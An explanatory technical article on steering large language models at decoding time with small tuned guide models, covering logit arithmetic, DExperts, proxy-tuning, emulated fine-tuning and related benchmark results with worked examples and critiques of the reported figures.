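# Small models steering larger models at decoding time: what transfers and what is lost

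## How a small model changes a large model's next token

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Decoding-time steering methods change the probabilities of each next token during generation without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In one common form, the changes come from a much smaller model. Researchers train the small model to follow instructions, decline harmful requests or reason at length. They then use its predictions to shift a large model's probabilities toward the same behavior, without training the large model.

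Tuning a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) takes hardware that few groups own, and companies often keep the weights of their best models private. A model with 7 billion parameters is far cheaper to tune, which makes it appealing to tune a small model and use it to steer a large one. Most papers in this field call the aim alignment, by which they mean that a model follows instructions and matches human preferences, not that it holds good values in a wider sense. But a small model also knows less than a large one, so its guidance may pass on its mistakes as well as the behavior it was tuned for. The large model may then end up little better than the small one, or worse than it was without help.

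### Logits, softmax and the next token

At each step a language model takes in the text so far and computes one number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

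P(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The program then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the division in softmax cancels it. Only the differences between logits matter, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities (their log-odds). Adding c to one token's logit therefore multiplies that token's probability by e^c, before softmax rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Steering by arithmetic on logits relies on this.

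### The formula

The method runs three models side by side on the same text: the large model; the tuned guide, a small model after training for the wanted behaviour; and the untuned guide, the same small model before that training. For every token in the vocabulary it computes

guided logit = large model's logit + α × (tuned guide's logit − untuned guide's logit)

The difference in brackets is the offset. The number α is the guidance weight, which some papers write as 1/β. At α = 0 the large model runs as usual, at α = 1 it receives the offset at face value, and a higher α exaggerates it. In terms of probabilities the same rule reads

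guided probability ∝ large model's probability × (tuned guide's probability / untuned guide's probability)^α

If tuning doubled a token's probability in the small model, at α = 1 the formula also doubles that token's probability in the large model, before the final rescaling.

The reason to expect this to work is that a tuned model's logits equal its old logits plus the change from tuning, as *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) spells out. The formula keeps the large model's old logits and approximates the change with the small pair's. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies the same formula with two small models trained on different data. It states that for an exact match, the difference between the original model and the one it is meant to imitate must be linear in logit space. This means that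 scaling the small models' offset by a single α must give the change the large model would have undergone, for every token. Nothing in the training of the two sizes guarantees this, so the accuracy of the approximation has to be tested by experiment.

*Domain Differential Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used an early version of this method to adapt a translation model trained in one field, such as law, to another, such as medicine. The method adds the difference between two language models' log-probabilities to those of the translation model. One language model is trained on text from the new field and the other on text from the old. Across eight pairings of fields and languages, adding this difference raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 1.15 to 2.79 points. Adding the new-field model's log-probabilities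 alone changed the score by between −0.41 and +0.14 points.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) applied the formula to open-ended text and gave it the form that later work uses. It used two tuned guides to make GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) produce less toxic text. The "expert" was tuned on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the "anti-expert" on about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. With α set to 2, the method added the expert's logits to the large model's and subtracted the anti-expert's. For the average harmless prompt, GPT-2 Large alone had a 52% chance of producing something toxic at least once in 25 attempts. Guides of the same size reduced that to 12.8%, and guides of only 124 million parameters reduced it to 11.8%. In this early test, the small guides reduced toxicity at least as much as the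 large ones, but they also reduced fluency more. Perplexity, which is higher the less probable the text is under a reference model, rose from 25.5 to 38.2 with the small guides and to 32.4 with the large ones.

Two later papers replaced the anti-expert with the untuned small model, so the offset contains only the changes made by tuning. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derived this version by treating tuning as reward maximisation. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as *DExperts*, named it proxy-tuning. It has since become a standard baseline. *CoSteer* (2025), for example, tests it on newer Qwen and Llama models, in one case using a 0.6-billion-parameter model to guide a 32-billion-parameter one.

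### What the method needs

The formula doesn't require access to the large model's weights, but it does require the model's logits for the entire vocabulary, which commercial services rarely provide. When Liu and colleagues applied *DExperts* to GPT-3 Ada, OpenAI's API returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, so they reweighted only those. The chance of toxic output still fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

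GPT-3.5's interface gave probabilities for only five tokens and could not continue a half-finished answer, so Liu and colleagues limited their proxy-tuning experiment to multiple-choice questions about recent news, where the answer is a single letter. Further training on relevant news articles raised the accuracy of their guide, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, from 28.4% to 37.2% on these questions. Applying the guide's offset raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. A guide can therefore improve a much more accurate model, provided that tuning moved the guide in a useful direction.

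All three models must also share a vocabulary, since the formula adds and subtracts logits token by token, but they need not belong to the same family. Hayase and colleagues removed the vocabulary requirement by converting each model's token predictions into predictions about the next byte, a unit common to all text. This let them guide Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, though it slowed generation.

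Each token takes three forward passes (full computations through a network), one by the large model and one by each of the two small models. Liu and colleagues found that running the three models one after another took about 2.4 times as long as running a directly tuned model when the large model had 13 billion parameters. At 70 billion, it took about 1.5 times as long, because the small models account for a smaller share of the total time. A pilot version that ran the models in parallel on three processors was about as fast as the tuned model on one.

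In the same experiments, the offset changed the most probable token at only 13.5% of steps on arithmetic problems and 24.6% on prompts designed to elicit toxic text. Intervening at every step can also do harm when the guide is very weak. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, studied a 4-million-parameter guide that accepts or rejects the large model's proposed tokens, and found it close to maximum uncertainty at most steps. They then let it intervene only where it was confident and the token was informative, which skipped about half of the steps. On general instruction-following tests, an automated judge preferred the results to those of constant intervention by a net margin of up to 12 percentage points. Their guide does not supply an offset, so the finding applies to the formula only by analogy. But a fixed α has the same weakness, because it gives the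 offset equal weight at every step, whether or not the guide's tuning prepared it for that step.

### Steering a large model or enlarging a small one

At α = 1 the terms of the formula can change places:

large model + (tuned guide − untuned guide) = tuned guide + (large model − untuned guide)

Both sides give the same logits and so the same text, but they suggest different descriptions. On the left, a large model receives the effect of tuning. On the right, a small tuned model receives the effect of scale, meaning the difference between a large pretrained model's predictions and a small one's. Mitchell and colleagues call this second operation up-scaling. The bracketed difference on the right is also the core of *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large one's and uses no tuned model.

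Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model correctly puts its probability on places but favours the wrong city. The small untuned model spreads its probability over the year of birth and both cities. The large model favours the correct city over the wrong one, but it has not learned to answer the question asked and gives much of its probability to the year. Dividing the small tuned model's probabilities by the small untuned model's gives a ratio that favours places over years but does little to favour one city over the other. When the large model's probabilities are multiplied by this ratio, the correct city has the highest probability. The small model's lack of knowledge about the city does no harm here because it was present both before and after tuning, so the division cancels its effect.

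Mitchell and colleagues warn that when the model in the denominator gives a token almost no probability, the ratio can become very large and make a nonsensical token the most likely choice. *DExperts* addresses this by discarding every token outside the large model's own most probable set before adding the offset. This also prevents the guides from introducing any token to which the large model gave a very low probability. Such tokens may be useful. In the proxy-tuning experiments, for example, guides tuned on arithmetic problems got the large models to mark their final answers with four hash signs, a convention of the training data, in more than 99.7% of cases.

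### When the guide overrules a correct answer

The cancellation in the Yo-Yo Ma example fails when tuning makes the small model more confident in a mistake. Suppose the only possible continuations are the right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. Tuning has taught the small model to refuse less often, but the model is badly informed, and the wrong answer's probability has risen the most.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
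|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Untuned guide | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Tuned guide | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Tuned ÷ untuned | 0.67 | 1.75 | 0.33 |
| Guided model, α = 1 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Guided model, α = 2 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

At α = 1 the products are 0.467, 0.350 and 0.033, and dividing each by their sum gives the row in the table. Refusals have become less likely, which was the purpose of the tuning, and the right answer is still the most likely, so greedy decoding still produces it. Sampling now produces the wrong answer 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the large model alone. At α = 2 the wrong answer becomes the most likely.

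The weight at which the lead changes hands follows from the log-odds. The large model's margin in favour of the right answer is ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.25. Tuning moved the guide's log-odds in favour of the wrong answer from ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29 to ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.25, a shift of 0.97 before rounding. Each unit of α takes that much off the large model's margin, so the margin reaches zero at

flip point = large model's log-odds margin / guides' log-odds shift against it = 1.25 / 0.97 ≈ 1.30

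If the shift is zero or favours the right answer, no positive α can make this wrong answer the most likely. For example, a tuned guide with probabilities of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 refuses less than the untuned one but keeps the same three-to-four ratio between the right answer and the wrong one, so it doesn't change the large model's ratio between the two at any α.

The formula also implies that, with the same two guides, a large model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.02 switches to the wrong answer only when α reaches 4. If the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.42, it switches at about 0.14. Guidance at an ordinary strength therefore has little effect on the large model's confident choices but can easily reverse narrow ones. If the guide's tuning favors the correct answer, the same arithmetic turns narrow errors into correct answers. Since all three models condition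 on the chosen token, one reversal early in a chain of reasoning can alter everything after it.

The example also shows the effect of subtracting the untuned guide. If the method multiplied the large model's probabilities by the tuned guide's alone, the right answer would score 0.70 × 0.20 and the wrong one 0.20 × 0.70. The two tie at weight 1, and any higher weight puts the wrong answer ahead. Without the untuned guide in the denominator, the small model's original leaning towards the wrong answer also counts against the large model's choice. Subtraction helps here only because the untuned guide already favoured the wrong answer. Had it favoured the right answer by 0.40 to 0.30, tuning would have caused a larger shift towards the wrong one, which would then take the lead at a weight of about 0.81, earlier than with no subtraction.

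### Four scores for judging a guided model

These reversals and corrections together determine the guided model's benchmark score, which can disappoint in two ways, one for each reading of the formula. The first is degradation, where the guided model scores below the large model alone, and it matters to anyone trying to steer a large model. Anyone trying to enlarge a small model may instead find a cap, where the guided model scores close to the tuned guide and well below what the large model reaches after the same kind of training. Detecting both requires scores for the large model alone, the tuned guide alone, the guided model, and the directly tuned large model.

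The usual summary figure uses only three of them:

share of the gap closed = (guided − large model alone) / (directly tuned − large model alone)

This measure is 0 if guidance achieved nothing and 1 if it matched direct tuning. As long as direct tuning helps, a negative value means guidance made the large model worse. The measure leaves out the tuned guide's own score, so it can't show whether that score caps the guided model's. Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), used a different zero point. They trained large models on labels produced by small ones and measured the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 at the small model's score and 1 at the directly trained large model's. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) repeats this definition, and Mitchell and colleagues normalise their results the same way. The choice of zero point can reverse the conclusion,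 as it does for the proxy-tuning results on CodexEval, a set of Python programming problems scored by the percentage solved in at least one of ten attempts. The table shows these results beside two from Hayase and colleagues.

| Test and large model | Large model alone | Tuned guide | Guided model | Directly tuned | Share of the gap closed | Same, with zero at the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
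| CodexEval, Llama 2 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 71% | −33% |
| CodexEval, Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 9% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 | not reported | – | – |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 | not reported | – | – |

At 13 billion parameters, guidance closed 71% of the gap, but the 7-billion-parameter guide did better on its own. At 70 billion, the guided model beat the guide by 1.8 points and remained 18.5 points short of direct tuning. The gains were limited at both sizes, but guidance did not make either model worse.

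The newer results lack the fourth score, that of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same recipe as the guide. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, the guided Llama 3.1 scored 33.5, the same as its guide. That looks like a cap, but without the fourth score we can't tell how much higher the guided model could have gone. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the guided model beat both the unguided large model and the guide by more than 20 points, so guidance did not make the large model worse or hold it to the guide's level on that test.

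The large model's score without guidance also needs careful interpretation because it depends heavily on the prompt. Hayase and colleagues put five worked examples before each GSM8K problem, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 55.3% without guidance. Liu and colleagues gave no examples in their proxy-tuning tests, and the much larger Llama 2 70B solved 9.6%, largely because a model without instruction tuning has trouble answering a question presented on its own. When the baseline is this low, much of the gain from guidance may come from answering in the expected form, which could hide a loss of underlying ability.

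## Emulated fine-tuning: scaling pre-training and fine-tuning separately

Mitchell and colleagues called their version of the steering formula emulated fine-tuning because it imitates the result of pre-training a model (the long first stage, spent predicting ordinary text) at one size and fine-tuning it at another. They used it mainly to find out which abilities came from which stage, by enlarging one stage and holding the other fixed.

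### Tuning as reward maximisation

Their derivation of the formula treats tuning as reinforcement learning. A reward r(x, y) scores how good answer y is for prompt x. Training raises the average reward but charges a penalty for drifting from the untuned model. The penalty is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is zero when the models agree. Training looks for the model that maximises

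average reward − β × KL(tuned model, untuned model)

where β sets the price of drifting. To solve this, define a target that multiplies the untuned model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

target probability of y = untuned probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Written in terms of this target, the quantity to maximise becomes

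β × log Z(x) − β × KL(tuned model, target)

Training can't change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible tuned model is the target itself. Rearranging its definition gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(tuned probability of y / untuned probability of y) + β × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which answers score higher. The remaining log-ratio is the implicit reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used this mapping between models and rewards to train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

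Mitchell and colleagues apply the mapping to any tuned model, including one trained to imitate written answers. The mapping always works because a model is, by construction, optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratio. Since this is true of every model, it is not evidence that training a larger model in the same way would produce the same implicit reward.

### Replacing the reference model

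The solution separates the untuned model, which contains what was learned in pre-training, from the reward, which contains what tuning added. Mitchell and colleagues keep the small pair's reward and replace the small untuned model with a large one. The β in the reward cancels the β in the exponent, which leaves the steering formula at α = 1, applied to whole answers. For other values of α, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that raising the ratio to the power α gives the model that training would have produced with a penalty of β/α, so doubling the guidance weight corresponds to halving the penalty. Their proof covers a model and its own tuned version, which are the same size.

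Down-scaling, Mitchell and colleagues' term for the reverse of up-scaling, adds a large pair's offset to a small untuned model. It has little practical use, since anyone who has the large tuned model can sample from it directly with less compute, but it isolates the effect of tuning at a larger scale.

### Whole answers and single tokens

Applying the formula to whole answers would require a sum over every possible answer, which no computer can carry out. Mitchell and colleagues instead apply it to each next token and rescale at that step. The exact calculation would include one more factor:

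exact next-token probability ∝ large model's probability × guides' ratio × F

F is the product of the ratios for all later tokens, averaged over everything the large model might write after that token. It is high when the token leads towards text that the guides' tuning favoured. The token-by-token method leaves F out, which assumes it is the same for every token. If the large model were identical to the untuned guide, F would always equal 1 and leaving it out would have no effect. With a different large model, F can vary from token to token.

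Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show how much rescaling at each token can distort the combined probabilities. They multiplied GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist is" by its probabilities after "My favorite author is", hoping to find people who were both. Rescaling at each token gave too little weight to "Carl Sagan" and too much to "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. When they compared the scores with those from a prompt asking outright for a physicist and author, the correlation was 0.958 if they multiplied the probabilities of whole completions and 0.090 if they rescaled token by token.

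That example combines two prompts and has no tuned guide, so it doesn't measure the error in emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Guo and colleagues made the same token-by-token approximation with a model and its own tuned version, and found that the result behaved very much like a retrained model. The error can evidently be small when both models share their pre-training.

The guides' ratio also looks ahead in its own way. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that for an optimally tuned model

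β × log(tuned / untuned) = reward for this token + value after it − value before it

Here "value" means the expected reward, net of the penalty, from that point on. A token can therefore have a high ratio even if it leads to reward only later. But in up-scaling, the value depends on how the small model would continue. Suppose a problem has a short algebraic solution that the small model usually gets wrong and a long solution that it usually gets right. Tuning will make the small model less likely to use the algebra, and the formula will apply the same shift to a large model that could have done the algebra correctly.

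### When the swap is exact

Call the change in a token's log-probability from before tuning to after it the tuning shift. At α = 1, the condition for an exact match given in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* requires that, in every context and for every token,

large model's tuning shift = guides' tuning shift + a constant

The constant can differ from one context to the next, because softmax cancels it. Whatever remains after removing the constant is the error.

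Suppose that direct tuning would raise the large model's log-odds of naming a place instead of a year by 3, but tuning raised the guide's by only 2. The guided model then falls short by 1, so its odds of naming a place are about 2.7 times too low. Suppose also that tuning moved the guide's log-odds by 0.5 towards the wrong city, while direct tuning would have moved the large model's by 0.2 towards the right one. The error on that choice is 0.7, of which 0.5 comes from the guide's shift towards the wrong city.

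The swap would be exact for whole answers if both sizes were tuned to the exact optimum of the same reward with the same β. Imitation can break this condition even when training succeeds. If both sizes learned to reproduce the same set of written answers perfectly, they would become identical, and the tuned guide alone would perfectly emulate the tuned large model. The formula would still multiply the tuned guide's probabilities by the ratio of the untuned large model's probabilities to the untuned guide's, which would make the result wrong. Real training falls well short of perfect imitation, but whether the swap works depends on the kind of tuning as well as on the sizes.

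The guides must also score text unlike their own, since the larger model they steer draws on its own knowledge in its answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well implicit rewards generalise beyond the training distribution.

### The experiment

Mitchell and colleagues tested three families of models, all with guides of 7 billion parameters.

| Family | Untuned models | Tuned models | Tuning |
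|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7B and 65B | Vicuna 7B and 33B | Imitation of conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT |
| Llama 2 | 7B and 70B | Llama 2 chat 7B and 70B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| Falcon | 7B and 180B | Falcon instruct/chat 7B and 180B | Imitation of shared dialogues |

They took 256 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dialogues, which are mostly everyday requests, and 256 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of science, history and other subjects. For each prompt, they sampled answers from the small and large tuned models and from the up-scaled and down-scaled models. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and scored its helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied.

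On the scale used, 0 is the small tuned model's score and 1 is the large tuned model's. The large untuned model was not included, so the dialogue results can reveal a cap on performance but not whether steering made the large model worse. The Llama 1 results are also weaker because the tuned model at the top of the scale was about half the size of the 65-billion-parameter model being steered, as the largest Vicuna had 33 billion parameters.

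| | Helpfulness, up-scaled | Helpfulness, down-scaled | Factuality, up-scaled | Factuality, down-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues, Llama 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Dialogues, Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| Dialogues, Falcon | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.58 | −2.39 |
| ELI5, Llama 1 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| ELI5, Llama 2 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| ELI5, Falcon | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.58 | −1.53 |
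| Published average | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

Up-scaling gained 67% of the factuality difference between the two tuned models but only 30% of the helpfulness difference. Down-scaling gained more of the helpfulness difference than of the factuality difference. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a larger pre-trained model mainly adds factual knowledge, while tuning at a larger scale mainly adds helpfulness. A large model steered by a small guide therefore makes fewer errors than the guide but is only a little more helpful. The guide limits helpfulness most clearly for Llama 1 on ELI5, where up-scaling gained just 9% of the difference.

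Down-scaling beat up-scaling on helpfulness in all six comparisons, while up-scaling did better on factuality in five of the six. The exception is again Llama 1 on ELI5, where fine-tuning at the larger scale gained 79% of the difference and pre-training at the larger scale gained 43%.

The down-scaled Falcon models made more errors than the small tuned Falcon, which gave them two negative scores. The published average of 0.31 is correct only if those scores count as zero; with their actual values, the average is −0.35. The size of the negative scores is hard to interpret, because a narrow gap between the two tuned models would magnify any difference. Mitchell and colleagues also ran the 180-billion-parameter Falcon models at reduced numerical precision for down-scaling, which they say probably affected quality. Still, the two scores suggest that an offset from a much larger pair can make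 a small model perform worse.

### How far to trust GPT-4's verdicts

To check GPT-4's error counts, Mitchell and colleagues asked paid annotators to look for errors in a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model's answers to 100 ELI5 questions. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on whether an answer contained any errors in 61% of cases. GPT-4 found errors in about half of the answers, so agreement by chance would be about 50%.

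The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points. If GPT-4 was also right whenever it agreed with the annotators, its overall accuracy would be about 91%, compared with 70% for the annotators. That is a best case because nobody checked the answers on which the two agreed.

The check is better evidence that GPT-4 can detect errors than that it can count them, and the experiment relied on counts. Counting errors also favours short or vague answers, which make fewer claims that could be wrong. For helpfulness, Mitchell and colleagues relied on earlier studies of GPT-4 as a judge and ran no human comparison of their own. The broad contrast between 0.67 and 0.30 probably doesn't depend on these details, but small differences between cells in the table are weak evidence.

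### A test that needs no judge

Programming problems avoid the difficulty, since a program either passes its tests or fails. Mitchell and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, to try a stronger form of up-scaling:

guided logit = tuned guide's logit + b × (large model's logit − untuned guide's logit)

The factor b, which they write as β, multiplies the effect of scale, whereas the guidance weight α multiplies the effect of tuning. This β is not the training penalty. The two versions of the formula coincide only when α and b both equal 1.

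| Llama 2 model | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|
| Tuned guide, 7B | 12.8% |
| Large model alone, 70B | 20.7% |
| Up-scaled, b = 1 | 22.0% |
| Up-scaled, b = 1.2 | 24.4% |
| Up-scaled, b = 1.5 | 25.6% |
| Directly tuned, 70B | 28.0% |

Mitchell and colleagues report that up-scaling closed 84% of the gap, a figure measured from the tuned guide's score at b = 1.5. Measured from the untuned large model's score, up-scaling closed 67% of the gap at b = 1.5 and only 18% at b = 1, the setting used in all the dialogue tests. That 18% amounts to two more problems than the large model solved without help. The up-scaled model did not degrade, but at b = 1 most of its advantage over the guide was already present in the untuned large model.

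On ELI5, raising b from 1 to 1.5 brought the error count close to that of the directly tuned model. Helpfulness fell somewhat but stayed above the guide's.

### Where the large model changes the answer

Up-scaling left the guide's predictions almost unchanged for most tokens but changed a few sharply. In an answer about the calories in a cup of chopped cauliflower, one of the sharp changes was to the calorie figure. Mitchell and colleagues used this pattern to speed up generation. The tuned guide drafts a block of tokens, and the large model and the untuned guide check the block all at once. Drafting eight tokens at a time raised speed on the dialogue prompts from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second without changing the output. Ordinary sampling from a single 70-billion-parameter model produced 9.3 tokens per second.

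They also tried truncation to limit the extreme ratios that very improbable tokens can produce. They found the smallest set of tokens that held a chosen share of the tuned guide's probability. For tokens outside that set, they fixed the ratio of the large model's probability to the untuned guide's at 1, so the large model could not change those tokens' probabilities relative to one another.

| Share of probability in the set | Errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
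|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the effect as a mild improvement, but errors fell only at the 0.95 setting, and the difference would be about three errors over 256 prompts. The stricter settings raised the error count by about a sixth. A plausible reason is that the guide sometimes gives the correct fact a low probability, and truncation then prevents the large model from raising that probability.

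### Mixing a helpful guide with a harmless one

Because the guides' contribution is a reward, a user can combine several rewards and choose the balance during generation. Mitchell and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 2 7B, one on preferences for helpful answers and one on preferences for harmless ones. They then applied a weighted average of the two offsets:

guided logit = large model's logit + λ × (helpful guide − untuned guide) + (1 − λ) × (harmless guide − untuned guide)

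Setting λ to 1 uses only the helpful guide, and setting it to 0 uses only the harmless one. The choice matters when helping the user conflicts with avoiding harm, as when someone asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars. Moving λ between the extremes smoothly traded helpfulness against the share of harmful answers, with no retraining. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with the 70-billion-parameter one improved the whole trade-off, giving more helpful answers at a given rate of harm. GPT-4 again judged both qualities. The comparison did not include a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the two objectives, so it does not show how much of the benefit of direct training the mixture captured.

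### The same swap in image models

Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, applied the idea to flow models, which turn random noise into an image or video over many small steps. At each step the model predicts a velocity, the direction and rate at which the noisy image should change. Their method subtracts the velocity predicted by a small untuned model from the one predicted by its tuned version, then adds the difference to the velocity of a larger, frozen model.

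Xie and colleagues proved that at any single noise level this addition is exactly equivalent to reweighting the large model's distribution by the small pair's ratio. The method is still approximate in two ways, both of which have counterparts in text. It reweights separately at each noise level, which is not the same as reweighting finished images, and it uses the small pair's expectation of future reward in place of the large model's.

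Guiding an 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion model with a pair of 2.5-billion-parameter models raised its score from 0.68 to 0.90 on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number and arrangement. The small tuned model scored 0.93 by itself, so the larger model added nothing on this measure. On HPS v2.1, an automatic score of human preference, the large model scored 0.336 with guides tuned for a different preference reward, compared with 0.307 without guidance and 0.332 for the small tuned model. Xie and colleagues did not compare the guided model with a directly tuned large one, so neither result shows how much of the gap between the untuned and tuned large models guidance closes.

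## Proxy-tuning Llama 2: one 7B guide, two larger models

The emulated fine-tuning study compared guided models with tuned ones in its dialogue tests, but never with the large model alone. Liu and colleagues included that comparison when they tested the same formula, which they called proxy-tuning. They used 7-billion-parameter guides to steer Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B, with α set to 1 in the main experiments. The results therefore show how much of a larger model's advantage remains when the guide stays the same size.

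The untuned guide was always Llama 2 7B. The tuned guide was Llama 2 chat 7B for instruction-following, Code Llama Python 7B for programming and, for single tasks, a copy of Llama 2 7B that the researchers trained themselves.

### Instruction-following and the 88% average

AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 judged how often a model's answers to them were better than those from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GSM is the same test as GSM8K. ToxiGen prompts the model with a list of hateful statements about a group of people, and a classifier checks whether the response is also hateful. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. Liu and colleagues used a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version. For the open-ended version, two classifiers built on GPT-3 judged whether each answer was both true and informative.

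| Scores in % | AlpacaFarm | GSM | ToxiGen (lower is better) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned guide, 7B | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 13B alone | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| 13B guided | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B directly tuned | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| 70B alone | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B guided | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
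| 70B directly tuned | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

The paper reports that guidance closed an average of 88% of the gap at 70B and 91% at 13B across the five columns. Recomputing from the printed scores gives 87% and 92%. The share closed varies widely between tests. The last column below calculates that share with the score of the 7B guide running alone in place of the guided 70B model's score.

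| Share of the gap closed | 13B guided | 70B guided | 7B guide alone, on the 70B scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 95% | 97% | 91% |
| ToxiGen | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 105% | 121% | 107% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 82% | 65% | 52% |
| GSM | 77% | 53% | 32% |
| Average | 92% | 87% | 76% |

The 121% arises because the guided 70B model beat the directly tuned one on open-ended TruthfulQA, and this surplus offsets shortfalls elsewhere. Counting the 121% as 100% would lower the average to 83%. On the two tests with a fixed answer key, guidance closed 65% and 53% of the gap.

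Much of the average also reflects what the guide could do alone. Llama 2 chat 7B already avoided toxic text and won 82.5% of the AlpacaFarm comparisons, so it would have closed 76% of the gap by itself. Adding the 70B model raised that figure by 11 percentage points. At 13B, the larger model added only about 5 points.

Guided scores rose with the size of the large model, but on the answer-key tests they rose more slowly than directly tuned scores. Moving from 13B to 70B added 5.6 points on GSM under guidance and 19.4 points under direct tuning. The guided 70B model solved slightly fewer GSM problems than the directly tuned 13B model (32.0% against 32.4%) and trailed it by 2.4 points on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. Both large models scored at least as well with guidance as without it on these tests, and the guided models beat their guide everywhere except for a 0.1-point difference on ToxiGen.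 But on the two answer-key tests, guidance at 70B produced only between half and two-thirds of the improvement that direct tuning did.

### The cap in code

With Code Llama as the guide, even the steered models' advantage over the guide mostly disappeared. CodexEval is another name for HumanEval, and DS-1000 has Python problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Liu and colleagues used 200 of the DS-1000 problems. Both scores are estimates of the percentage of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts.

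| | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned guide, 7B | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B alone | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B guided | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B directly tuned | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B alone | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B guided | 70.7 | 50.6 |

Three of the four guided scores were lower than the guide's own, so in those cases running the 7B guide alone would have given better results with much less compute. The exception, 70B on CodexEval, was only 1.8 points higher than the guide. At 13B, the guided model trailed the directly tuned one by 12.9 points on CodexEval and 14.1 on DS-1000. Guidance raised the 13B model's CodexEval score by 32.0 points, but the 70B model's by only 8.7.

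The prompt probably doesn't explain this result, because untuned models are suited to completing a half-written function. *Code Llama* (2023), which introduced the guide's model family, reports 34.8% and 59.4% for the untuned Llama 2 models on the same ten-attempt measure, close to the 33.7% and 62.0% in the table.

Liu and colleagues explain the cap by rewriting the formula as the code guide plus the difference between a large and a small untuned model. Adding that difference did not improve the guide. They suggest that general pre-training at a larger scale does little for a model already tuned for a particular domain.

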